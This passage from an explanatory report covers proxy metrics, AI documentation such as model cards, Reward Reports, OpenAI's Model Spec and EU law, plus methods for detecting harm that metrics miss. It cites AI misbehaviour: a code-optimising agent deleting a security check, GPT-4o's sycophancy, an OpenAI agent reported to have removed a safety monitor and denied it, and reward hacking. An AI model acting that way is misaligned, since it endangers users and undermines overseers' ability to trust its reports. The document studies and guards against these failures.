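They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, which is the quantity that a model learns to predict. For each one they looked at the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores:

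| Label | Black patients among those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. That group also accounted for more of the illness the programme was meant to treat, but somewhat less of the spending. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might prefer to predict avoidable costs, since a good programme can prevent emergency visits but not every expensive treatment.

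The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. This was a test on past data, so it does not show how many patients later received more help or became healthier.

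Journalists identified the product as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Within days of the study's publication, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm unless the company could show that it was not discriminatory. In 2024 the federal government issued a rule requiring health care organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

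The case is an unusually clear proxy failure, because the researchers could compare the proxy with direct measures of health.

### Audits, experiments and legal records compared

Suppose a parents' group suspects that a video feed makes teenagers lose sleep. An audit could compare what the feed shows at midnight with a newest-first list, and might find that the ranking favours long series whose episodes end on a cliffhanger. That would be good evidence about the ranking, but it wouldn't show any effect on sleep, because an auditor who sees only the feed doesn't know when anyone went to bed. Obermeyer and colleagues could go further because the hospital held both the health care algorithm's scores and the medical records of the same people. But they measured who was selected, and would have needed another study to learn how missing the programme affected patients' health.

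A field experiment that randomly gave some teenagers a different feed could show whether the feed affected their sleep during the experiment. The result might not hold if the feed changed for everyone. If a whole platform stopped rewarding cliffhangers, creators there would make fewer of them, and teenagers might also go to bed earlier because their friends had stopped posting.

Legal records can show whether managers knew that users were losing sleep and accepted it, which an audit or experiment can't. OpenAI's internal documents might similarly show whether its managers knew about and accepted its models' flattery. But lawyers on each side choose the documents that help their case, and a memo in which an employee worries about users' sleep doesn't prove that they lost any.

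Meta's settlement could produce better evidence. The new limits apply to teenagers in the participating states, and if Meta keeps its old settings elsewhere, researchers could compare how teenagers' sleep changes in both places. The comparison would not be randomised, so other differences between the places could bias the results. But it would test a change to the whole platform that affects friends at the same time, which a browser extension cannot make.

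## How teams can record what they intended and what happened

Lawyers in the lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta have to work out from old memos and emails what the companies wanted their products to do. A team can make its intentions much easier to establish by writing them down before launch.

### Why the intention has to come first

Suppose a company has an AI agent speed up the program behind its online shop. After a month, the program runs 30 percent faster, but customers wait almost as long as before and a security check is missing. If nobody wrote down what the agent was meant to achieve, a manager can say the aim was to cut run time and call the project a success. The manager may sincerely believe this, because people easily misremember an old aim to fit what they achieved. The team then has no way to show that the result differed from what it intended.

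Researchers guard against the same temptation by publishing their plans before they collect data, as Cheng and colleagues did in their experiments on flattery.

The written goal has to be specific enough that the team can tell if it missed it. Almost any outcome could fit "improve the customer experience", so a better goal would be "customers wait at least 20 milliseconds less, and every security check stays in place". An early record can also protect a team by showing that a side effect was a trade-off, for example if managers expected the faster program to need more memory and accepted this.

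### Model cards, system cards and Reward Reports

A model card is a short document that developers publish with a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed the format. At the time, people compared models mainly by their scores on test data, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). One of a card's nine sections covers the uses and users that the developers had in mind, along with uses they consider out of scope. Others cover ethical considerations, such as foreseeable risks, and metrics, which should reflect the model's potential real-world effects.

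An intended use is narrower than an intended objective. A model card for a code optimiser could give its intended use as "speeding up server programs", rule out use in medical devices and report the average speed-up, without recording whether anyone waits less. A card also describes the model at one moment, so it omits later effects unless the developers revise it. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that such cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model's outputs affect.

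Large AI companies also publish system cards, which report how a model and its safeguards performed in tests before launch. Their value depends on which tests the company thought to run. A system card for the GPT-4o update of April 2025 could have accurately reported good results and still missed the model's sycophancy, because none of OpenAI's tests tracked it.

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a form for documenting systems that keep changing after launch. They argue that issuing a new model card with every update would not be enough, because a card doesn't record why the designers chose a training method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would change their minds. Despite its name, the form also suits systems not trained by reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recommends this approach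 for any system that takes in data from its surroundings and serves a goal its designers set.

Of the six parts of a Reward Report, the one on intent comes closest to what a team needs for spotting divergence between intended and actual impact. The designers describe the system's goal in words, list the metrics in the reward signal and explain why they chose them. They also list "oversight metrics", which they watch but do not optimise, and explain why these are not in the reward signal. These would include a team's guardrail metrics. Finally, the designers describe known cases of reward hacking in similar systems and how their own system avoids it.

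Another part of a reward report sets the date of the next review and the events that would bring it forward, such as an oversight metric crossing a safety threshold or a demand from a group with the power to call for an audit. At each review, the designers record what they changed and why in a changelog. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes the reports as a way to compare a system's behaviour with what practitioners had anticipated, and proposes that they eventually become part of certification.

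The main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from its users. Meta had published model cards for it. With help from the designers, Gilbert and colleagues wrote a report that went beyond the cards. They asked which metrics Meta used to judge the chatbot, how often it would retrain the model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation. One possible metric was conversation length, which would reward a chatbot for keeping people talking.

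The standard form has no field for the person who approved a launch. Its trigger events lead only to a new review of the report, so a team that wants a rule for stopping has to add one.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. It is partly a target, since the company usually describes behaviour it hopes to reach within about three months, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). When OpenAI published that account in March, the Spec committed the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

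On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not anticipate. Because these passages are public, OpenAI would struggle to claim that it had intended flattery if another update made the model sycophantic.

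In October, OpenAI expanded the Spec's guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, such as deleting a security check while speeding up a program. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI also moved this guidance from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. According to an AI model he consulted, the move makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they offer little help in hard cases.

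OpenAI's Model Spec covers how models should behave, but not how users fare or how OpenAI judges its product teams. OpenAI has released tests of whether its models follow the Spec. Newer models do better, though OpenAI notes that this is partly because the tests hold older models to more recent rules. A model could pass every test and still leave its users lonelier, because the tests present sample situations and do not follow people over time.

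OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec, teach the wrong behaviour by accident or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that make it behave wrongly elsewhere. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed a week before the October update that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

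### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make providers of high-risk systems document much of what a team should record. The European Commission's *Annex IV* gives the full list, which includes the system's intended purpose, what the provider designed it to optimise, why the performance metrics are appropriate, and which unintended outcomes the provider can foresee. Providers must also describe later changes to the system and how they will monitor its performance after launch.

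A requirement to justify the metric in writing could have helped with the American health care algorithm that selected patients by predicted cost. Its manufacturer would have had to explain why spending was a good measure of how much care people needed. A reader who knew that Black patients often receive less care could have objected before any hospital used the algorithm.

The Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The definition, reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex IV Technical documentation referred to in Article 11(1)*, covers promotional and sales statements as well as instructions, so a company would have trouble advertising a chatbot as a companion while describing it to regulators as an office tool. But the intended purpose is only a use, so "making code faster" would qualify without any statement of what users should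 gain. Providers must record only trade-offs that concern the Act's own requirements.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems that are on the market before the new dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

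Most of the systems discussed so far will probably remain outside these rules. Ordinary chatbots and social media feeds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the new regulation, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety, so a tool that speeds up an online shop is unlikely to count as high-risk. Where the duties apply, the documentation goes to regulators and certifying bodies, so users will not normally see it.

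The Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, separately requires social media platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year and publish a report. The assessment must cover risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks, but the law does not expressly require them to name the metrics they use to judge those systems. A platform could therefore report a risk to teenagers' sleep without disclosing that it rewards its engineers for longer sessions.

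Another provision of the same law makes platforms explain their recommender systems in their terms of service. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that these explanations contained essentially nothing about metrics. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about which signals count most, and for both these were engagement signals.

### What *Better Feeds* would make public

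Moehring and colleagues, a group of 16 specialists from universities, industry and civil society, want the law to require more. Platforms would have to publish every source of data they use in ranking, including the company's other products, and the weight each value in the ranking gets. To protect trade secrets, platforms would report only which quarter of the range each weight falls into. Under this rule, outsiders might have learned that Twitter put replies in the top quarter and likes in the bottom one, but not that a reply could count 27 times as much as a like.

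Platforms would also have to publish how they measure long-term value to users, meaning how well a feed serves what people want on reflection. Each platform could choose its own measure, but would have to explain the calculation, the period it covers and the groups it is calculated for, such as the most active 1 percent of users. Separate figures for heavy users could reveal harm that an average hides. Regulators could check a platform's results against their own user surveys, which Britain and Australia already conduct regularly.

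A company would reveal most about its priorities by disclosing the metrics it uses to judge its product teams. A platform may track thousands of numbers, so outsiders would learn little from a complete list. They would learn more from the few that affect engineers' pay and recognition. If a company publishes user satisfaction surveys but rewards its teams only for time spent, outsiders can see that time spent is likely to take priority when the two conflict. Moehring and colleagues would regard team metrics that consistently cover only engagement as "cause for alarm".

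These metrics are also easy to fake, because a company could publish one set and use another. The group therefore recommends independent audits. It expects disclosure to push companies towards better metrics, which is plausible but unproven. Even full disclosure would show only what a platform measures, so people would still have to guess what the company hoped to achieve for them.

### A one-page record for a code optimiser

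A team can fit the most useful parts of these documents on one page. The following record, with invented details, is for the AI agent that speeds up the online shop. The launch date is 2 March.

| Entry | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | 2 March | Customers wait at least 20 milliseconds less for a page, and the shop otherwise works as before |
| Metric | 2 March | The program's average run time on 500 recorded customer requests |
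| Why the metric should track the objective | 2 March | Customers wait 400 milliseconds, and the program accounts for 100 of these. Cutting its run time by 30 percent should save 30 milliseconds |
| Goals that must not get worse | 2 March | The security checks on the attached list; correct prices and orders; memory use, which may rise by up to 10 percent |
| Who could be harmed | 2 March | Customers whose payment details leak; staff who have to repair faults at night |
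| Stopping threshold | 2 March | Stop if a change weakens a listed check without a security reviewer's approval, if prices or orders are wrong, if memory use rises by more than 10 percent, or if customers wait less than 20 milliseconds less after four weeks |
| Observed effects | 30 March | Run time fell by 30 percent, but waiting time fell by only 12 milliseconds. Memory use rose by 8 percent. On 11 March a reviewer found that a change had removed the length check from the address form. Prices and orders stayed correct. Energy use: not measured |
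| Decisions and their author | 2, 11 and 30 March | Launch; stop, restore the check and resume; keep the finished changes but end the project. Ana Ruiz, head of engineering |

The third entry commits the team to a prediction. Run time fell by exactly as much as the team had assumed, so customers should have saved 30 milliseconds. They saved 12, so the drop in run time overstated the benefit by 18 milliseconds. Perhaps the recorded requests were unlike real ones, or the extra memory slowed other programs on the same machine. Without the prediction, the team could have reported a 30 percent speed-up, and nobody would have had reason to ask why customers saved so little time.

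The missing length check is an omitted goal. The team found it because the record listed the checks to protect. A limit on scanner warnings might not have been enough, since the scanners in Chen and colleagues' experiment missed some deleted checks.

Teams should set the stopping threshold before launch, when they have less to lose by being strict. A rule such as "if two of our five testers think something is off, we wait a week" would have made OpenAI's decision about the GPT-4o update easier, though it would also have delayed some harmless updates.

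"Not measured" belongs in the record because a reader could easily take a blank to mean that nothing happened. The decisions need a named author so that people know whom to ask and so that someone has a reason to read the page before signing it.

The team can store the record with its code, in a system that logs the date of every edit. If the goal changes for a good reason, the team adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place, as in the changelog of a Reward Report.

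### Objections

Forms like this can become empty paperwork. A busy team may fill one in with stock phrases the evening before launch, while its managers count completed forms as a sign of safety, which makes the form a failed proxy. A reviewer can guard against this by checking that the form names an observation that would make the team stop, which a phrase like "We will monitor security" doesn't do. The team can also program its software to block further changes when a measured threshold is crossed, so that ignoring the record takes a deliberate decision.

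There is little direct evidence on whether such documents change decisions. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate Reward Reports with four systems, but do not test whether completing one changes what a team does. The missing memory figures in Peng and colleagues' study suggest that teams need a prompt to record such figures, but are not evidence that a team would have rejected any proposal after seeing them.

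A company with many launches could run its own experiment by requiring the record for a random half of them and comparing how many launches it later reverses in each group. If it normally reverses 10 percent and the record cut this to 5 percent, it would need about 435 launches in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Reversals are an imperfect measure, because a record that helps teams notice harm could lead to more of them. An independent reviewer who does not know which launches had a record could also look for harm in both groups.

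A list of foreseeable harms can help anyone who sues the company, and its lawyers may object to keeping one for that reason. Florida's complaint against OpenAI, for example, quotes the company's own statement about GPT-4o. But a company without a record can still be sued, and will find it harder to show that it took care. The online shop's page would show that the team foresaw that a check could be lost, looked for that loss and restored the check. A company is most exposed if it wrote down a serious risk, saw it happen and carried on. This gives companies a reason to keep their records vague, which is an argument for requiring the most important entries by law.

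Secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing a record than to keeping one, because competitors cannot see an internal record. For public disclosure, Moehring and colleagues suggest that authorities allow exceptions, for example when a team's targets would reveal an unreleased product. They also limited their proposals for the United States to reduce the risk that courts would strike them down for violating free speech. An auditor can check a confidential record on the public's behalf, as Meta's auditor will under the company's settlement with the states, but people then have to trust an assessment they may never see.

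## How teams can detect harm that their metrics miss

The run time of the online shop's program did not show that its length check was missing. A team has to look separately for harm that its metric does not measure. It can do some of this before launch, when mistakes are easiest to correct, but some kinds of harm appear only after many people have used a product for months.

### Before launch

The most direct method is to test every goal that must be kept each time the system changes. For the shop, a test could send the address form a 10,000-character entry and confirm that the program rejects it. This test would fail as soon as an agent deleted the length check, whereas the scanners in Chen and colleagues' experiment missed some deleted checks. Each goal needs its own test because a system can score well on one while failing another. Kadadekar found that compressed models kept their quality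 but stopped refusing harmful requests.

Tests of how a chatbot affects people take more work to design. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) built a test for replies that could leave users with false beliefs or make personal judgements and decisions for them. An AI model wrote 3,600 conversations, many ending with a user who wanted a claim confirmed or asked what to do. The researchers told a second model to behave badly, collected ten replies to each conversation, and kept the 360 conversations most likely to draw harmful replies. A developer could run these conversations on every new version of a model and count the harmful replies. Because the researchers selected for harmful replies, the count wouldn't show how common they are in ordinary use, but a rise between versions would be a warning.

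Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should rerun such tests after every major update. They also want tests of long conversations, because a reply that is harmless once may do harm when repeated. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Weeks of comforting answers can delay an honest look at the situation.

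Microsoft advises teams to break a complex change into simple ones before an A/B test, so they can measure the effect of each. This makes a fault easier to trace. But the parts of OpenAI's April 2025 update each looked beneficial on their own, so a team should also test the combined version.

Tests cover only the goals that somebody listed, so a team also needs experts who try the new version and object to anything that seems wrong. These experts need the power to delay a launch. OpenAI's testers had doubts but lacked that power. If reviewers can delay a launch for a week without proving there is a problem, the team should record whether each warning turns out to be right. If 9 of the first 30 warnings are right, managers can weigh a 30 percent chance of a real fault against a week's delay. However, reviewers are few and have little time, so they will tend to miss slow harms and harms to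 people unlike themselves.

### Guardrails during an A/B test

Airbnb uses guardrail metrics to stop one team from improving its own numbers at another team's expense. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes three conditions, any of which sends an experiment to the affected teams for review:

| Guardrail | What triggers a review |
|---|---|
| Impact | The metric falls by more than a set threshold, *t* |
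| Power | The estimate is too noisy, for example because its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) exceeds 0.8*t* |
| Significant negative | The metric falls by any amount that chance is unlikely to explain; suited to sensitive metrics such as revenue |

At the highest noise this allows, the impact guardrail would miss about one in ten changes that truly lower the metric by twice the threshold, and would flag about one in ten changes that have no effect on it. A team can reduce both errors by running the test longer or on more users, but this slows its work.

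Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and the company stopped about five of them after review. The rest could have been false alarms or losses the company accepted.

A team that tests its main metric mostly wants to avoid launching something useless. Spotify's *Guardrail metric* points out that with a guardrail, the bigger danger is missing real damage. An ordinary test is badly suited to catching that damage, because a team can pass by testing too few users for any harm to reach statistical significance.

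*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) uses non-inferiority tests for guardrail metrics. The team sets the largest loss it would accept and must show that the true loss is smaller. Suppose it would accept a 1 percent fall in completed orders. If the plausible range for the change runs from −0.7 to +0.3 percent, the new version passes. If the range runs from −2.2 to +1.8 percent, it fails, although an ordinary test would have found no significant harm.

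Requiring a change to pass every guardrail also makes harmless changes harder to launch. If a harmless change has an 80 percent chance of passing each of ten unrelated guardrails, its chance of passing them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. A team that wants many guardrails therefore needs much larger tests.

### When the average hides the people who lose

Suppose a new feed makes 98 percent of users better off by 0.10 points on some scale of well-being and the other 2 percent worse off by 3.00 points. The average change is

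0.98 × 0.10 − 0.02 × 3.00 = +0.038

A guardrail on average well-being can show a small improvement even when some users are harmed. If 20,000 of a million users each lost thirty times as much well-being as each of the others gained, the average would still rise slightly.

A team can find the loss by comparing results for different groups of users. If everyone who loses is under 18, and under-18s make up a tenth of users, then a fifth of under-18s lose. The average change is −0.52 for under-18s and +0.10 for adults. But this works only if the team records the characteristic that the harmed users share, and it may not know, for example, who has an eating disorder. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. At 5 percent significance, a team that checks 20 groups with no real effect in any of them will, on average, find an apparent effect in one.

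LinkedIn has a method that doesn't require knowing the groups in advance. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, borrowed the Atkinson index from economists, who use it to measure income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount of something and rises as the amounts become more unequal. A company chooses how strongly the index reacts to inequality. At one moderate setting, for amounts *x*, the formula is

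index = 1 − (average of √*x*)² ÷ (average of *x*)

The researchers multiply the total by 1 minus the index to find the evenly shared total that the company would value equally. Take a site with ten users who each visit once a day, and two changes that both double the total number of visits:

| Daily visits | Total | Index | Equally good even total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone visits once | 10 | 0 | 10 |
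| Everyone visits twice | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Four users visit five times, six stop coming | 20 | 0.6 | 8 |

Both changes look equally successful on average, but by this index the second is worse than no change. Saint-Jacques and colleagues applied the index to thousands of LinkedIn experiments and found that changes with no effect on the average often still affected some users.

The index covers only the data the company feeds into it. Visits measure engagement rather than welfare, so the six users who stopped coming might be glad they did. The index also misses harm when people trade places, because it compares how unequal the groups are without following individuals.

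### How many users it takes to find a rare harm

Serious harms are often rare, which makes them hard to detect even with a perfect measure. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises some harm from 1.0 to 1.5 cases per thousand users. By the usual convention, which GitLab, a software company, also recommends to its staff, a test should have 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. This means a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the versions do not differ, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. With *p* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.0015, each group needs

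*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *r*(1 − *r*)] ÷ (*r* − *p*)²

or about 78,000 users. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance and power. In a test of this size, the team would expect about 78 cases with the old version and 117 with the new one.

With only 10,000 users in each group, a team would expect 10 cases in one group and 15 in the other. A gap of that size often arises by chance, so the team would have only about a 17 percent probability of detecting the harm. If the harm were a hundred times rarer, the team would need nearly 8 million users in each group.

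### Long-term holdout groups

Most A/B tests last two weeks or less, so they miss slow effects as well as rare ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, many of them from 15 online platforms. At least seven platforms also test some single features for three months or longer.

A longer test can reverse the result of a shorter one. When Facebook limited some users' notifications to relevant ones, they spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that Instagram now sends fewer and more varied notifications and gets higher engagement rates. Bing once deliberately worsened its search results for some users. Those users put more effort into rewording their searches, which a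 count of searches might have recorded as success, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Teams running long experiments have to isolate the right cause. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pinterest removed fresh content from one group's feeds and an equal amount of randomly chosen content from another's. Without the second group, the company could have mistaken the effect of showing less content for the effect of showing nothing fresh. Showing fresh content had a short-term downside, but the later gains in retention outweighed it.

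The experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare, and that published research exaggerates them because they make interesting stories. In 95 percent of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But large platforms run at least 10,000 tests a year, and at the Netflix rate about 500 of those two-week decisions would change if the tests ran for two months. Two months may also be too short. In a test of advertising on Pandora, a music service, some effects after a year were more than double those after two months. Companies also tend to stop tests with very bad early results, so they have little long-term evidence about the most damaging changes.

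A holdout group can show that dozens of changes together left other users worse off, but not which of the changes were responsible. The company also has to withhold improvements from the holdout group, which is one reason it may keep the group small or end the experiment early.

The main weakness of holdout groups is that companies usually measure their own goals, such as retention and revenue. A holdout group can detect harm to users only if somebody measures the users' welfare. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, warn that relying on retention can miss or even worsen problems such as addiction. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run 12-month holdouts continuously, publish the results and report harms to groups at risk.

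### Testing whether a proxy still works

Long-term results also let a team check its proxies. Suppose a chatbot company treats a thumbs-up as a sign that an answer helped, and asks 1,000 users a week later whether it really did. With invented numbers:

| Conversations | Helped, after a thumbs-up | Helped, without a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 580 of 680 (85%) | 164 of 320 (51%) |
| Practical tasks (900) | 540 of 600 (90%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
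| Personal advice (100) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

In the pooled data, a thumbs-up looks like a good proxy for user welfare because practical tasks outnumber personal advice nine to one. For advice alone, a thumbs-up is associated with worse outcomes for the user, so a company that trained its model on thumbs-ups would probably make its advice worse.

User ratings may fail to reveal harm. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations that their classifier flagged as potentially distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't prove that users preferred the harmful part, because they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

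A proxy that is correlated with a goal across users may not move with it when the product changes. People who click a lot on a shopping site may also buy a lot because they like shopping, but a misleading headline can raise clicks and lower purchases. A better test is whether past product changes that raised the proxy also raised the goal. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes a way to score this. Say the long-term goal clearly changed in 20 past tests, and the proxy clearly moved in the same direction in 12 of them and in the opposite direction in 3. The score is (12 − 3) ÷ 20, or 0.45. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* finds that proxies which respond more readily in the short term tend to detect fewer changes in the long-term goal.

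Chance can make a proxy look better than it is. If the group with the new version happens to contain more keen shoppers, both its clicks and its later spending will look high, even if the change did nothing. One remedy is to split the customers in each experiment at random and measure the proxy on one half and the goal on the other. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, did this with 262 experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando. One simple method of choosing proxies had an apparent benefit of 0.562 when the same customers were used to make each decision and to measure its benefit, but only 0.249 when different customers were used.

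A team could instead estimate the shared error and subtract it, but this can make comparisons between proxies less accurate. In Provenzano's simulations of an archive like Zalando's, the simple method ranked two candidate proxies correctly 82 percent of the time. The most aggressive correction did so only 64 percent of the time, because it narrowed the differences between the candidates without removing the rest of the noise. That noise was large, since only about a tenth of the variation in the measured long-term effects was real. A company with a few hundred experiments may therefore be unable to tell a good proxy from a mediocre one.

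A proxy can pass all these checks and still fail once a team starts to optimise it. One workshop participant gave Sigerson and colleagues this example. A team finds that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days, so it sends a notification every 7 days. The notifications raise engagement on day 7, but not for the reasons that made it a good predictor.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) turns this into a formal definition. A proxy may correlate with the goal under the system's original behaviour and still be "hackable" if optimising it leaves the goal worse off than before. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), this means

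*J*(system optimised for the proxy) < *J*(original system)

where *J* is how well a system does on the true goal. In one of the first paper's examples, higher average traffic speed went with shorter commutes when people drove normally, but a system that optimised speed did worse on commuting times than ordinary drivers. A team should therefore measure the goal itself again after each round of optimisation and compare it with the value before the work began. Old data can't replace this check, because they describe how the system used to behave.

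### Ways to measure how users fare

In an item survey, a company asks users about one thing they have just seen, such as a video or an answer. It can survey a random sample of users, so a small group of very active people has less influence on the results than on likes or comments. Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues had often found that answers differed greatly depending on whether users were asked if a post made them angry or if it would make people angry. Most people answer 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube offered mostly favourable options, from "good" up to "absolutely outstanding", to separate videos that people loved from those they merely didn't mind.

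Surveys that ask about a longer period can reveal harm that no single piece of content shows. Meta has asked users whether they experienced problems such as bullying in the past seven days. Software that scans for abusive messages misses some of this, because the same words can be a joke from a friend or a threat from a former partner. Narrow questions work better than broad ones. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 percent, but general well-being did not measurably change.

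Neither kind of survey helps if users don't yet know how things will turn out. A person who gets a false booking confirmation may be pleased with the chatbot until they reach the airport. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking volunteers, days or weeks later, about regret or progress towards their goals. Researchers could add established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. A company that sends the same follow-up to both groups in an A/B test can compare the delayed effects of the two versions. However, few people reply. If 5 percent do, the earlier test for a rare harm would require about 1.6 million invitations per group.

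Teams can measure health and security outcomes without relying as much on what users notice or remember. A hospital can compare an algorithm's choices with blood tests, and a software company can pay testers to break into the optimised program and count the flaws they exploit. These measures are expensive and cover only part of welfare. Security testing, for example, does not measure whether a program frustrates its users.

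### Incident reports and outside audits

Users' complaints can alert a company to a serious harm long before any statistical test could detect it, but they are much less useful for harms that people don't recognise. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, users had sent personal messages written by Claude and regretted it, and people rated such conversations well below average. In others, users had adopted false beliefs with the AI's encouragement, and most of them still held those beliefs. People rated these conversations above average. A company that waited for complaints might never hear about the false beliefs.

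The number of reports is a poor measure of harm. Reports might rise from 40 to 60 a month because the harm has grown, because the product has more users, or because the company has made the reporting button easier to find. A team can investigate each serious report and then use a controlled comparison to find out how common the problem is.

Outside auditors can look for harms that a company has overlooked or would prefer not to find. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how a browser extension that reorders someone's feed can also insert survey questions among the posts. The extension can move harmful posts down fairly easily, but moving better ones up is harder because it receives only posts that the platform has already selected. Auditors still depend on insiders for medical records, internal metrics and the results of old A/B tests.

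### Is measuring welfare too noisy, intrusive or paternalistic?

Critics say that long-term welfare is too noisy to guide decisions, and Denton and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Diary studies and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale, and a user's mood depends on many things besides a chatbot. Random assignment separates the effect of any one change from those other influences, but the studies remain hard to run at scale. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which shapes people's lives without anybody checking the results. That is a good reason to measure welfare, but it doesn't make the measurements more accurate. Their more practical suggestion is to use follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only if they prove valid.

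Measurement can also be intrusive, since asking users about loneliness or regret means collecting sensitive data. Anderson and colleagues want companies to ask few questions and make answering voluntary. This protects privacy but introduces bias, because the people a product has hurt most may be the least willing to answer. Software can reduce the need for questions. Sharma and colleagues used a tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations. It summarised groups of similar conversations, so the researchers didn't have to read individual chats. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But some users may still object to software searching their conversations for signs of distress.

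The charge of paternalism is harder to answer, because people and cultures disagree about what a good life is. For example, a company that decides its users should spend less time gaming may be imposing its own taste. Anderson and colleagues propose that users choose whether they want an assistant that carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it should explain why, and the user should be able to overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels would still steer people.

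A company can measure an effect on its users without overriding their choices. If it learns that its feed makes people sleep half an hour less, it can tell them and offer a setting that stops the feed at midnight. The objection that companies shouldn't judge what is good for their users is also much weaker for some harms than for others. Hardly anyone wants their payment details stolen, so a company can count these thefts as harm without deciding what makes a good life.

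### When a guardrail becomes a target

Once launches or bonuses depend on a guardrail metric, people have a reason to satisfy it without protecting what it is meant to protect. For example, a team that must keep pages fast could delay loading part of each page until after the timer stops. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can also manipulate surveys by trying different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify what it wants to do. Users can manipulate measures too, for example by coordinating false reports against someone they dislike. Some platforms limit how much such reports count or give less weight to users they don't trust.

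A team can game a review threshold by keeping each harmful change small. If reviewers examine only changes that reduce a metric by more than 0.5 percent, a team can launch ten changes that each reduce it by 0.4 percent. All ten would avoid review, but together they would reduce the metric by about 3.9 percent. The same thing can happen unintentionally when ten teams each launch one change. Comparing users who receive all the changes with a holdout group that receives none would reveal the combined loss.

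A company can make its metrics harder to game by rotating some of them. It might keep three guardrail metrics fixed to track trends, and draw two more each quarter from a longer list that product teams don't see in advance. Someone outside those teams should choose them. Rotation makes results harder to compare over time, and a team can still neglect anything that is in neither the fixed set nor the longer list.

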